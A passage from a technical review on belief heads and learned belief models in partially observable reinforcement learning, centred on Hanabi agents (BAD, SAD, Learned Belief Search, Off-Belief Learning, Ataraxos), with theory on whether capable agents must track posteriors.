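Many designs give the policy a second route to the same information. For a larger game, a gridworld version of rock-paper-scissors, Moreno and colleagues built agents with two recurrent networks. The reinforcement-learning loss trained the first network, the prediction loss trained the second, and stop-gradients prevented either loss from training the other network. The policy received features from both. In the baseline agent, reward trained both networks, and the belief heads were read-only. The agents with prediction-trained networks earned more reward, which suggests that their policies used something in the prediction-trained features. But the first network could have inferred the opponent's strategy independently, and the policy could have relied on that inference.

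Humplik and colleagues also stop the policy and value networks' gradients from reaching the belief network, so they don't have to balance the two losses. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends a stop-gradient, to prevent conflicting gradients. On a task in which a robot had to discover a hidden sequence of tiles, their agent did better than one with a co-trained head. But its policy usually has its own recurrent memory, which gives it access to the entire history without going through the belief network.

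The policy in Humplik and colleagues' agent also takes its input from somewhere other than the reported distribution: the belief network's penultimate layer, which contains more information than the output. Moreno and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors agent is wired similarly. In both agents, the report is a parallel output, so overwriting it would leave the action unchanged. This wiring supports only the claim that the policy could use the features from which the report is computed, although Humplik and colleagues describe access to the belief state as a way to visualise what the agent is "thinking".

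A policy can also take as input a quantity that is called a belief, even though no loss scores its accuracy. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* describes an agent whose policy and value heads take only two inputs, μ for location and Σ for uncertainty. In the pilot experiment, the agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label, either +1 or −1, and at each step either guesses the label or waits for a small penalty. The main version trains on reward alone, so no scoring rule pushes μ and Σ towards the true posterior. The calibration figures don't test μ and Σ either, because they are calculated from the probabilities the policy gives to its two guesses. Adding targets from the true posterior lowered the average return on noisier episodes from 0.650 to 0.634, a small difference given three training runs and a reported spread of 0.015 for the first figure.

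### Leakage through the belief values

Even with every side connection removed, the predicted values can carry information beyond their stated meaning. Researchers found this problem, called leakage, in concept-bottleneck models, which first predict human-labelled concepts and then compute an answer from those predictions alone. Small variations in the predicted values can carry other information that helps with the answer.

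Suppose the card player's policy receives only the probability that the card is playable. The true probability is 0.75, but the agent should be more cautious when its team has one life left. The belief network receives the whole history, including the lives lost. If it outputs 0.74 with one life left and 0.76 with three, each output worsens the expected log score by less than 0.0003 nats. The policy can learn to pass at 0.74 and play at 0.76. An experimenter who changes the input from 0.74 to 0.76 will then turn a pass into a play, although both values are above the threshold of 2/3. The action depends on the belief network's output, but the policy is using the difference between 0.74 and 0.76 to distinguish one life from three.

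When the reward gradient reaches the belief network, training can create such a code, because a modest gain in reward outweighs the tiny loss in accuracy. A stop-gradient removes that incentive, but the policy can still exploit variations that are already there, and an imperfect belief network will have some.

A narrower channel would help, for example one that rounds the probabilities or passes on only a few samples, but it may reduce performance. In early experiments, Humplik and colleagues fed samples from the learned posterior to their policy, and the agent did worse.

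### The reporter problem

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of the problem with heads that share a model's features. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and a "reporter" is trained to use the model's internal features to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reporter might translate the model's own estimate of whether the diamond is there, or it might work out what a human would conclude from the camera footage. Both methods give the same answers wherever the human labels are correct, but the second fails if a thief has tampered with the cameras. A belief head has better labels, because the simulator records the hidden card. But the head can still either translate an estimate that the policy uses or calculate its own from the same features. If both are equally accurate, the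 prediction loss doesn't favour translation.

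## What have learned belief models in Hanabi shown?

In Hanabi, much of what a player can infer comes from a partner's choices instead of from the rules. To measure how much, researchers compare a belief model with the grounded belief, which uses only card counts and the literal content of hints. In the running example, the grounded probability that a hinted card is playable is 0.5, and knowing the partner's habits raises it to 0.75.

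In Hanabi agents, researchers have put belief estimates in the policy's input, on its trunk, in a search program that runs on top of it, or in the simulated outcomes it learns from. This placement strongly affects what an experiment can show about the policy's own belief.

### A public belief as the policy's input

If each player acts on a private belief about their own hand, then to interpret a partner's hint, a player needs a belief about the partner's belief, the partner needs a belief about that one, and so on. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) avoid this regress in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by using a public belief, the posterior over everyone's hands given only what all players can observe. Every player can therefore compute the same public belief.

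A policy that used only the public belief would ignore the partner's cards, which the acting player can see. The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, therefore chooses a rule instead of a single action. A turn in a two-player game goes like this:

- From the public belief B and other public facts, the policy network fixes a rule π̂ that assigns an action to every hand the partner might hold.
- The acting player looks at the partner's actual hand h and takes the action u = π̂(h).
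- Both players know π̂, because they run the same network with the same random seed. They can therefore rule out every hand for which π̂ gives a different action.

The update is

B′(h) ∝ 1[π̂(h) = u] · B(h)

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the partner's hand is X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule is to hint red for X and Z and to discard for Y. After a red hint, the probability of Y falls to 0, X rises to 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 and Z rises to 0.29. This holds even if all three hands contain red cards in the same positions, so that the literal hint fits each of them equally well.

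A two-player game starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands. Since that is too many to list, the program keeps a separate distribution for each card position. The probability that a position holds card c is proportional to

(copies of c unaccounted for) × (1 if the hints allow c, otherwise 0) × (likelihood of past actions if the position holds c)

The card counts and hints give the grounded belief, and the likelihood term adds what the players' choices imply. The program estimates the likelihood by sampling thousands of hands and counting how often π̂ would have produced the observed action. It then adjusts the distributions repeatedly so that they don't count the same copy of a card in several places.

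BAD has no prediction loss. The network learns a policy from reward, and the program calculates the belief from that policy.

The best BAD agent averaged 24.17 points in two-player games and reached the maximum of 25 in 58.6% of them. The best recurrent agents without the likelihood term averaged 23.62, or 23.92 when their grounded belief allowed for interactions between cards. These averages let a team keep its points after losing its last life, and scoring such games as zero lowers BAD's average to 23.92. Foerster and colleagues estimate that BAD's players got roughly 40% of their information from conventions. In one convention, a hint of red or yellow meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases.

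There is good reason to think that BAD's policy acts on the belief, because its network has no recurrent memory. A partner's earlier choices can affect the current action only through the belief and the public record of hints, plays and discards. BAD's better score than the recurrent agents is weaker evidence, because those agents also differed from BAD in architecture and in how they explored.

However, the public belief differs from what each player should believe about their own hand. If a player sees that their partner holds both copies of the red 4, the player knows they have no red 4 themselves. The public belief may still give a positive probability to the player holding one, because the partner doesn't know that they hold both copies. The policy network receives the partner's hand as a separate input and may correct for this internally, but BAD has no output for the corrected probability.

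An explicit belief also makes some mistakes visible. David Wu, who wrote a rule-based Hanabi program called FireFlower, reviewed some of BAD's games for Foerster and colleagues. In one endgame, an agent gave a hint that mainly moved the public belief about a card away from the truth. Its partner then discarded a useful 4 when it could have played a card. Wu could read the false belief directly, but one game isn't enough to establish that it caused the discard.

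### A co-trained head on the trunk

BAD needs a lot of sampling and some hand-written knowledge of the game. Hu and Foerster designed the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) to get similar benefits from a recurrent trunk, with an optional belief head. The trunk has one ordinary layer and two recurrent layers, and its features go to outputs that estimate the value of each action. These outputs never receive the belief head's predictions. The trunk does receive an explicit belief as an input, but it is BAD's simplest grounded belief, so the trunk has to learn what a partner's choices imply.

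Random exploration makes this harder. During training, an agent takes its preferred action u* with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from its |U| actions. If a partner sees a particular hand, the probability that it takes action u is therefore

(1 − ε) · 1[u = u*] + ε / |U|

The term ε / |U| is the same for every hand, so an action no longer completely rules out the hands for which the partner would have preferred something else. Suppose a partner has 20 possible actions and reserves one of them for a hand that occurs 1% of the time. Without exploration, that action identifies the hand with certainty. With ε = 0.1, the highest rate in SAD's training, the posterior is only

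(0.905 × 0.01) / (0.905 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) ≈ 0.65

An agent that learns from such games has little reason to trust the signal, and its partner has little reason to send it.

During training, SAD therefore shows each agent both the action its partner preferred and the action the game executed. The agent can base its inference on the preferred action, which removes ε from the update. After training, exploration stops and the two actions are always the same. Hu and Foerster tried this in a small game in which two players can guarantee 8 points without communicating, or get 10 if the first player's action reveals a card. The extra input raised the average score from about 9.5 to 9.97.

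The belief head, a separate part of the method, predicts the status of each card in the agent's own hand, so the correct prediction is the same for a red 3 and a blue 2 if both are playable. For each number of players, Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents with the head and 13 without it, then tested each agent on 100,000 games.

| Players | Score without head | Score with head | Perfect games without head | Perfect games with head |
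|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.87 | 24.02 | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 23.69 | 23.56 | 41.1% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 23.27 | 22.78 | 29.4% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 22.06 | 21.47 | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two-player gain in score is nearly five times its standard error. The losses with four and five players are about two and a half times their standard errors, and the three-player difference could easily be noise. Agents for three or more players were still improving when training stopped after 72 hours, so their scores aren't the highest they could reach. In five-player games, the agents with a belief-prediction head were sometimes ahead during training but finished behind.

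The prediction loss evidently changed how the agents played, since it was the only difference between the two groups. But the scores alone don't show whether the policy uses the predicted information. Hu and Foerster also give no accuracy figures for the head, so it is unclear whether it predicted the cards well in the five-player game, where the team played worse.

### A separate network for search

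A finished policy can often play better if a program looks ahead before each move. In Hanabi, looking ahead requires guesses about the hidden cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, build on an earlier method called SPARTA, which starts from a trained policy known as the blueprint. SPARTA samples possible hands for the searching player, tries the available actions with each hand, and plays out the rest of the game with everyone following the blueprint. It then averages the results for each action:

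Q(a | τ) = average of Q(a | τ, h) over hands h sampled from the belief

Here τ is the searching player's history. The program plays the blueprint's action unless another action scores more than 0.05 points higher.

SPARTA samples from the exact posterior, which is expensive. At every turn, the program has to run the blueprint for every possible hand and check whether the partner would have acted as it did. Learned Belief Search replaces this calculation with a neural network trained on the blueprint's games. A recurrent encoder summarises the history, and the network then predicts the n cards in the player's hand one at a time, from oldest to newest. Its loss is

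L = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | τ, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

where cᵢ is the true identity of card i. The blueprint stays fixed while the belief network trains, and it never receives the network's predictions. Only the search does.

The table gives average scores in two-player games, with the average time per game in brackets. Hu and colleagues also tried larger hands, and in the seven-card version they cut the hint tokens from eight to four to keep the game difficult.

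| Cards in hand | Blueprint alone | Search with learned belief | Search with exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 (under 1 s) | 24.48 (47 s) | 24.52 (215 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 (under 1 s) | 24.76 (42 s) | 24.82 (1,747 s) |
| 7 | 23.67 (under 1 s) | 24.26 (58 s) | Out of memory |

In the standard game, search with the learned belief achieved about 91% of the gain from exact search in less than a quarter of the time. Part of the time saving came from stopping each simulated game after 16 steps and using the blueprint's estimate of the remaining score. With full simulations, the learned version took 121 seconds. In 1,000 test games, the belief network predicted cards considerably better than the grounded belief but worse than the exact belief, especially late in the game.

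The search uses its belief in an unusually clear way. If the belief network gives the hidden card in the running example a 0.75 probability of being playable, about 75 of every 100 sampled hands contain a playable card. The average reward for playing is then 0.25, so the search favours playing over passing. Changing the network's output to 0.5 would lower the average to −0.5 and make the search favour passing. Overwriting the output therefore changes what the agent does here, unlike overwriting the output of a belief head attached to the trunk.

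Because the belief network is separate from the blueprint, its accuracy is no evidence of what the blueprint believes. A disagreement between the search and the blueprint doesn't show that the blueprint had a false belief either, because the search also looks ahead. The blueprint might have the correct probabilities and still misjudge what follows from an action.

An undertrained blueprint averaged 15.38 points after one hour of training, and search with a learned belief raised this to 19.27. The scores don't show why search helped. The blueprint may have failed to extract useful information from the history, or search may have corrected poor decisions that the blueprint made from good estimates.

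The belief network also depends on its partner following the blueprint. When Hu and colleagues let both players search independently, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. Each network now processed actions chosen by search as if they came from the blueprint. The team still scored higher than without search, so the beliefs remained useful.

### Training a policy to act on a chosen belief

Two agents that play well together may fail with other partners, because each training run can settle on its own conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, address this by controlling what the policy infers from past actions. The agent learns a policy π₁ that is best under a deliberately artificial assumption: everyone followed a fixed base policy π₀ up to now, and everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of a history τ is then

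V(τ) = average of V^π₁(τ, h) over hands h sampled from P(h | τ, π₀)

V^π₁(τ, h) is the expected score if the hidden hand is h and everyone follows π₁ from this point.

If π₀ picks actions at random, a partner's decision to give a hint carries no information beyond the hint's literal content, so the belief is the grounded one. In the running example, the belief for the hinted card is 0.5, however selectively the real partner gives hints.

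The training program makes the policy act on this belief by changing the outcomes from which the policy learns. First, a separate belief model learns to predict hands in games played by π₀. When the policy takes an action in its own training game, the program draws a substitute hand from the belief model and applies the same action to the game with that hand. The current policy supplies the partner's reply. The learning target is the resulting rewards plus an estimate of the value of the position reached. Since the hinted card is playable in half of the substitute hands, the average reward for playing it is −0.5, and the policy learns to pass.

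This wiring doesn't match any of the four designs exactly. The belief model has its own network, and the policy doesn't receive its output, but the belief still determines the values the policy learns. After training, the agent can play without the belief model.

Hu and colleagues reject the simpler plan of giving the grounded belief to the policy as an input, because the agents would still develop conventions and the belief would "simply lose its semantic meaning". For example, a partner could hint red whenever the newest card is playable. The grounded belief would correctly show which cards are red, but the policy could learn to treat those probabilities as an instruction to play the newest card. The policy would then depend on its belief input without using the probabilities as estimates of what the cards are.

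Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure over several levels. Level 1 uses a random base policy, and each later level uses the previous level as its base policy. They then measure cross-play, in which agents from independent training runs play together. The table also includes games with Clone Bot, which learned to imitate human players, and results for Other-Play, a method that discourages conventions based on interchangeable features such as the names of the colours.

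| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents came from earlier work and used a different network, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. But the gap between their self-play score of 23.97 and their cross-play score of 2.52 seems far too large for the network difference to explain. At level 1, self-play and cross-play scores are almost the same, as expected if the agents had learned no private conventions.

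The level-1 agents' choice of cards also fits the belief that shaped their training. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played, from hints and card counts. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, but Hu and colleagues inspected these plays and found that the cards were safe whatever their colour. Higher-level agents relied less on complete knowledge and more on what a partner's action implied.

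This is better evidence about the policy than an accurate prediction would be, because the experimenters chose a belief, trained the policy to act on it, and then observed behaviour that fits that belief. But the evidence is only about behaviour, and doesn't show that the network computes the belief internally. The network estimates the value of each action directly, and it could learn the right values without computing a probability for any card.

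Off-Belief Learning also gives a case where an accurate belief head should disagree with the policy. Level-1 agents tend to give hints about useful cards, so in their real games a hinted card is probably playable more often than the grounded belief implies. Suppose a read-only head were attached to such an agent and trained on those games with a proper scoring rule. Training would push the head towards the true frequency, which might be 0.75, while the policy would still act as though the probability were 0.5, even though each had learned correctly from its own training target.

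### Reading an unfamiliar partner

SAD agents may do poorly in cross-play because a newcomer can't interpret their conventions, or because the agents never learned to interpret unfamiliar ones. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained belief models on games played by one, six or twelve policies and tested them on an unfamiliar policy. The models were transformers, which process the whole history at once, and they predicted the hidden cards one after another. The policies came from 13 SAD agents and 12 Other-Play agents that differed only in the random seed of their training run.

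A belief model trained on several policies predicted the new policy's cards nearly as well as a model trained on that policy alone. Therefore, at least a network with experience of similar conventions could interpret the new policy's conventions.

A belief model can use the history of play to infer what sort of partner it has. In the earlier mixture of selective and indiscriminate partners, the best estimate of the probability that a first hinted card was playable was 0.625. Each hinted card that proves playable makes it more likely that the partner is selective. The probability for the next hinted card therefore rises to 0.65 after one such card and to 0.673 after two, which is just above the 2/3 threshold for playing.

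The experiments don't establish that the models worked this way, because policies trained by the same method may play similarly, and a model could then do well without identifying its partner. Muglich and colleagues speculate that a model generalises better if it trains on many policies, or on one that already plays well with the new policy.

Their SAD agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but 6.26 when paired with one another. (*Off-Belief Learning* reports a cross-play score of 2.52, although both groups downloaded SAD agents released with the same earlier work. Both scores are far below the self-play score.) So a separate belief model could learn to read conventions from other training runs, while the policies themselves couldn't cooperate with agents that used those conventions. The two tests differ, however, because a mixed pair produces games unlike those either agent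 plays with itself, and because the belief model had trained on several policies, whereas each SAD agent had trained only with copies of itself. A belief head on a SAD agent's own trunk might also have failed in cross-play.

Muglich and colleagues also studied what information the conventions convey by comparing a model that predicts exact cards with one that predicts only whether a card is playable, discardable or neither. For SAD agents, the second model's errors more clearly tended to be smaller when the new policy played well with some policy from the training set. Muglich and colleagues take this to suggest that SAD's conventions convey how to use a card more than which card it is, and that Other-Play's conventions do convey a card's identity. This conclusion concerns the information in players' actions. The partner's policy might store all of it or learn only which action should follow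 each hint.

### Recent systems

A more recent system, Ataraxos, applies the approach of Learned Belief Search to much larger games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* and apply it to Hanabi with two to five players, the Chinese card game dou dizhu, the board wargame Stratego and a smaller variant called Barrage Stratego. Stratego players hide the types of their pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. A policy network first learns through self-play. A separate belief network then learns to predict the hidden information in the finished policy's games, and the search samples from the belief network before each move.

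Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points in two-player Hanabi, 24.86 with three players, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five when every player searched. Sokota and colleagues call these records for every number of players. The two-player record is doubtful because *Learned Belief Search* had already reported 24.66 for exact search with a larger blueprint, and the difference is within the margin of error. The gains in games with more players are clearer in the share of perfect scores, which reached 89.9% with three players and 58.1% with five.

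Scores with Ataraxos rose steadily as more players searched, unlike with Learned Belief Search. A plausible reason is that Ataraxos penalises the search for moving too far from the original policy, so partners' actions stay close to those the belief network has learned to interpret.

Sokota and colleagues also tested how much the search depends on the belief network, though only in Stratego. They replaced the learned belief with the one that would be correct if the opponent moved at random. The agent's Elo rating, which is based on game results, fell from 2218 to 2148, compared with 2095 for the policy without search. The 95% intervals for the two searches overlap slightly, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On these estimates, search adds 53 points with the cruder belief and 123 with the learned one.

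The belief network estimates what the hidden pieces would be if the opponent played like Ataraxos, which a human doesn't. To make the network more robust, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training. The full system then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. This shows that the system works against a strong human, but not that the belief network predicted his pieces accurately.

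The policy network can also play very well on its own. In Barrage Stratego, Sokota and colleagues began their matches before the belief network had finished training, so the policy played without search. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Any estimate of the hidden pieces that guided those moves must have been inside the policy network rather than in the output of a belief head.

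## Does a good policy need the belief that the head reports?

Even a policy as strong as the one that played Barrage Stratego without search may not need a full posterior over the hidden pieces. An agent can act well on a much cruder summary of its history, and a belief head can then be accurate about distinctions that don't affect the policy.

### Sufficient and necessary

Because the posterior b is a sufficient statistic, an agent can use it in place of the history to value each action:

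Q(η, a) = Q_b(b, a)

where Q is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a after history η and acts optimally from then on, and Q_b gives the same number from the posterior alone.

The classical results on partially observable problems show that an optimal controller can be built on beliefs, but they leave open whether it has to be, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The complete history is also trivially sufficient, but that doesn't mean a good agent must remember everything.

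The posterior usually contains more information than a good policy needs. Some of it concerns facts that don't affect reward. In Hanabi, a posterior over one card's 25 possible identities has 24 independent probabilities, but in the running example the reward for playing the card depends only on the total probability of the playable identities. The posterior can also be more precise than the decision requires.

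### Four histories and one bit

Suppose the card player can reach four equally likely histories, with different probabilities that the hidden card is playable. Playing still earns +1 or −2, and passing earns 0. The policy's trunk stores a single bit, which is 0 after histories A and B and 1 after C and D. The policy plays when the bit is 1.

| History | True probability | Expected reward for playing | Best action | Read-only head's report | Separate network's report |
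|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1.7 | Pass | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | Pass | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | Play | 0.825 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.85 | Play | 0.825 | 0.95 |

The policy's average return is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.2375. A player who knew all four probabilities would choose the same actions and get the same average return.

A read-only head on this trunk receives only the bit, so the best it can report is the average probability within each pair, which gives a mean log loss of 0.537 nats. A separate network that receives the full history can report all four values, which lowers the loss to 0.457 nats. Both sets of reports are calibrated and always fall on the correct side of 2/3, so neither a calibration test nor a comparison with the agent's actions would distinguish them.

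The separate network is better by the usual standard. Its 0.080-nat gain comes from information about the card that is in the history but not in the policy's bit, which makes its report a worse account of the policy. A reader who saw the probability fall from 0.95 in history D to 0.7 in history C might expect the agent to be less committed to playing in C. But the policy can't distinguish the two histories, and no change to the policy head would let it do so.

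The read-only head groups the histories as the policy does, but the policy alone doesn't determine the numbers the head reports. If history C became three times as common as D, the head's best report for that pair would fall from 0.825 to about 0.76, even though the policy and its bit stayed the same.

### What a summary must predict

The one-bit summary works because the agent decides immediately. Now suppose the agent always sees one more sign before choosing. The sign is favourable for 75% of playable cards and 25% of the others. After history D, the agent should play whatever the sign, because even an unfavourable one leaves the probability at 0.86. After history C, an unfavourable sign lowers the probability to 0.44, and the agent should pass. The old bit no longer suffices because it has the same value after C and D.

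The agent only needs to distinguish three groups of histories. It always passes after A, always plays after D, and follows the sign after B or C. B and C can now share a memory state, although they called for opposite actions before. The distinctions a policy needs therefore depend on what the agent will still observe and decide, and they needn't follow the order of the probabilities.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give general conditions under which a summary of the history supports good decisions. An information state is a function of the history that is enough to compute the expected reward and predict its own next value. In an alternative definition, the agent can update the summary step by step and use it to predict the next observation. The posterior over hidden states meets these conditions,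 but so can much smaller summaries that don't refer to hidden states.

The approximate version allows some error in each prediction. *AURA* (2026), a paper on memory for robot policies, restates the two conditions for a summary z of the history h:

- The reward predicted from z and action a differs from the expected reward given h and a by at most ε.
- The predicted distribution of the next summary differs from its true distribution given h and a by at most δ, under a chosen measure of distance between distributions.

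Subramanian and colleagues show that a policy computed from such a summary is close to optimal, and they bound the loss. They also show that agents can learn these summaries from data, so a designer can train for them without labelling hidden states.

Even these conditions are stricter than the original card decision requires. Good reward predictions are enough for good actions, but an agent can also act well with poor ones. The best single prediction of the reward for playing after A or B is −1.1, which is off by 0.6 in both cases, so the one-bit summary has ε = 0.6. Because passing is known to earn exactly 0, this guarantees only that the agent loses at most 0.6 per decision. It actually loses nothing, because the reward for playing is negative in both histories and passing is therefore better regardless of the size of the loss. An exact information state would have to distinguish all four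 histories, since each gives playing a different expected reward.

### Models that preserve only values

Similar reasoning applies to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. These agents often estimate the value of a position with a Bellman update, which adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next position. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

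Suppose the card has a 0.75 probability of being playable and the game ends after this decision. An accurate model predicts +1 with probability 0.75 and −2 with probability 0.25. A second model predicts a reward of 0.25 every time. Both models give the same expected value for playing the card, and an agent that plans with either one plays it. But the second model contains no uncertainty and no probability that the card is playable. A researcher who looked inside it for the agent's belief would find a forecast that is wrong in every game, because the payoff is never 0.25.

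The choice of policies and functions determines how far such a model can differ from the real environment. If the game continued, a model might have to reproduce the average value of the next position under several different value functions, and fewer substitute models would meet that requirement. Grimm argues that models with limited capacity should be trained to get values right instead of to reproduce the environment in full. Grimm also argues that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the same principle, says that these models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. A hidden fact that a belief head predicts well may be one of those aspects.

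### What trained networks keep

None of this shows that trained networks use minimal summaries. Gradient descent puts no particular pressure on a network to discard a harmless distinction. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate action values, then compared the networks' features with the correct posterior to measure how much the networks retain.

Their measure was mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it by training a second network T to score pairs of features and posteriors. T learns to give high scores to pairs that came from the same history and low scores to mismatched pairs, and its performance gives a lower bound:

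I ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

In the T-Maze, the simplest task Lambrechts and colleagues used, the first observation reveals whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor. The agent has to walk to the crossroads and turn the right way. The researchers trained five kinds of recurrent network, four times each, and tracked return and mutual information during training. With a corridor of length 50, the linear correlation between the two was 0.82. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer maze, a maze with random movements, and two tasks in which the agent climbed a mountain using noisy altitude readings. The mountain tasks have continuous states, so the researchers represented the posterior in those tasks by a cloud of sampled states.

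In the length-50 maze, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. The best networks had about 6.5 bits, close to the theoretical limit of 6.67. An agent that can see the crossroads when it arrives needs to remember only one bit, the direction of the treasure. So these networks stored far more information than they needed to choose actions, and most of the extra must have been about their position in the corridor.

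A likely explanation is that they were learning values. The treasure is worth 4 and the discount is 0.98 per step, so the value of walking on rises from about 1.5 at the start to 4 at the end, although the best action along the corridor never changes. Lambrechts and colleagues note that a value function generally needs a richer statistic than an optimal policy does. In an agent whose policy and value heads share a trunk, a read-only belief head might likewise succeed by reading information that the trunk stores for the value head and that the policy head doesn't use.

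The basic T-Maze is also a weak test of belief, because the history fully determines the state. For this reason, Allchin declines to describe a similar task, steering a hidden automaton, as belief-tracking. The maze with random movements and the mountain tasks do involve uncertainty, and the relationship with return held there too.

In another experiment, the researchers added up to four hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy observations of them. During training, the networks' information about the relevant variables rose and their information about the irrelevant ones fell, which suggests that learning favours what control requires. Although it fell, the networks in the T-Maze with four extra variables still had more information about those variables than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The amounts kept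 changing long after the policy had become optimal. A belief head attached at that point could have predicted the drifting variables to some extent, even though the agent didn't need them to choose good actions.

These experiments measure what information the features contain but do not test whether the policy uses it. Networks that retained more information about the relevant state also tended to achieve higher returns, which is some evidence that the policy uses it. However, longer training or a better memory design could also explain this correlation by improving retention and return separately.

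### Agents with many goals

The one-bit player is optimal for only one set of payoffs. If the penalty for a failed play rises from 2 to 5, the threshold rises to 5/6, so the player should pass after history C and play after D. Its one bit can't distinguish these histories, and their combined chance of success, 0.825, is just below 5/6, so its best option is to pass every time and score 0. A player that could distinguish them would average 0.175. If the penalty falls to 0.5, the threshold is 1/3, and the player should play after B but not after A. An agent that has to do well at all three penalties must respond differently to all four histories.

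So there is an argument that sufficiently capable agents need detailed predictive knowledge after all. The best-known version is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It covers goal-conditioned agents, which receive a description of a goal along with the history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with error

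|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent with n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.10.

The proof shows how to estimate a transition probability from an agent's choices. Suppose some action leads to a particular state with probability 0.7. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet by starting with action L and then reaching that state at most k times in ten attempts, or by starting with action R and reaching it more than k times. At k = 6, R is the better choice, with a 65% chance of meeting the goal. At k = 7, L is better, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches from R to L between these values, and the switch reveals that the probability is around 0.7. Richens and colleagues also prove that a short-sighted agent, whose every goal must be met immediately after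 its first action, can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent's policy is deterministic.
- The agent observes the full state.

The last condition, that the agent sees the full state, excludes the cases for which designers add belief heads. Such an agent has nothing hidden to form a belief about. The theorem instead recovers the rules by which states change, which are T in the Bayesian update. An agent could have T exactly right and still compute a poor belief b. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables, and that their theorem doesn't establish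 how the agent uses its model.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last two conditions. The result still recovers transition probabilities, even where every state looks identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to true states, which the agent may be unable to see. Once the agent has chosen between L and R, it can meet the goals by moving at random until the required events happen, without knowing where it is or whether it has succeeded. The policy makes its only informed choice at the first step, and that choice depends on T, so the result doesn't show whether the agent tracks its current state. Cifuentes adds that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing even the transition probabilities.

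Nayebi's theory comes closer to addressing beliefs. Its agents see only observations and bet on what they will observe after a given sequence of actions. In Hanabi, an agent can bet that a card is playable, because playing the card reveals whether it is. The theory doesn't cover hidden facts that never affect an observation.

When an agent makes fair bets on whether an event will happen, low regret limits how much it can forget. An agent that can't distinguish history A from D must fall at least 44% short of the best possible success rate, averaged over the two, because the correct bets are opposite and both are fairly safe. Merging C and D doesn't lower its success rate, because they call for the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect fair betting doesn't, in general, reveal the underlying probabilities.

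More varied bets do. Suppose the agent can win either if the card is playable or if a lottery with known probability λ pays out, and must choose one. Offer it K lotteries, with λ spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The share of offers in which it prefers the card is an estimate of its probability. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent at history C prefers the card to the seven worst lotteries, which gives 0.7. Nayebi's bound on the mean squared error is

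2 × average regret + 1 / (4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that bound to 0.15. With only one lottery, the bound barely constrains the probability.

Given these results, the answer depends on the range of decisions an agent faces. Nayebi states that tasks can force an agent to make only the distinctions they test. Hanabi's range of decisions is intermediate. Its agents pursue one score, but a failed play does far more harm with one life left than with three, so the threshold for playing changes during the game. A policy that handles these situations well must distinguish hands more finely than one bit allows, though perhaps less finely than a belief head does.

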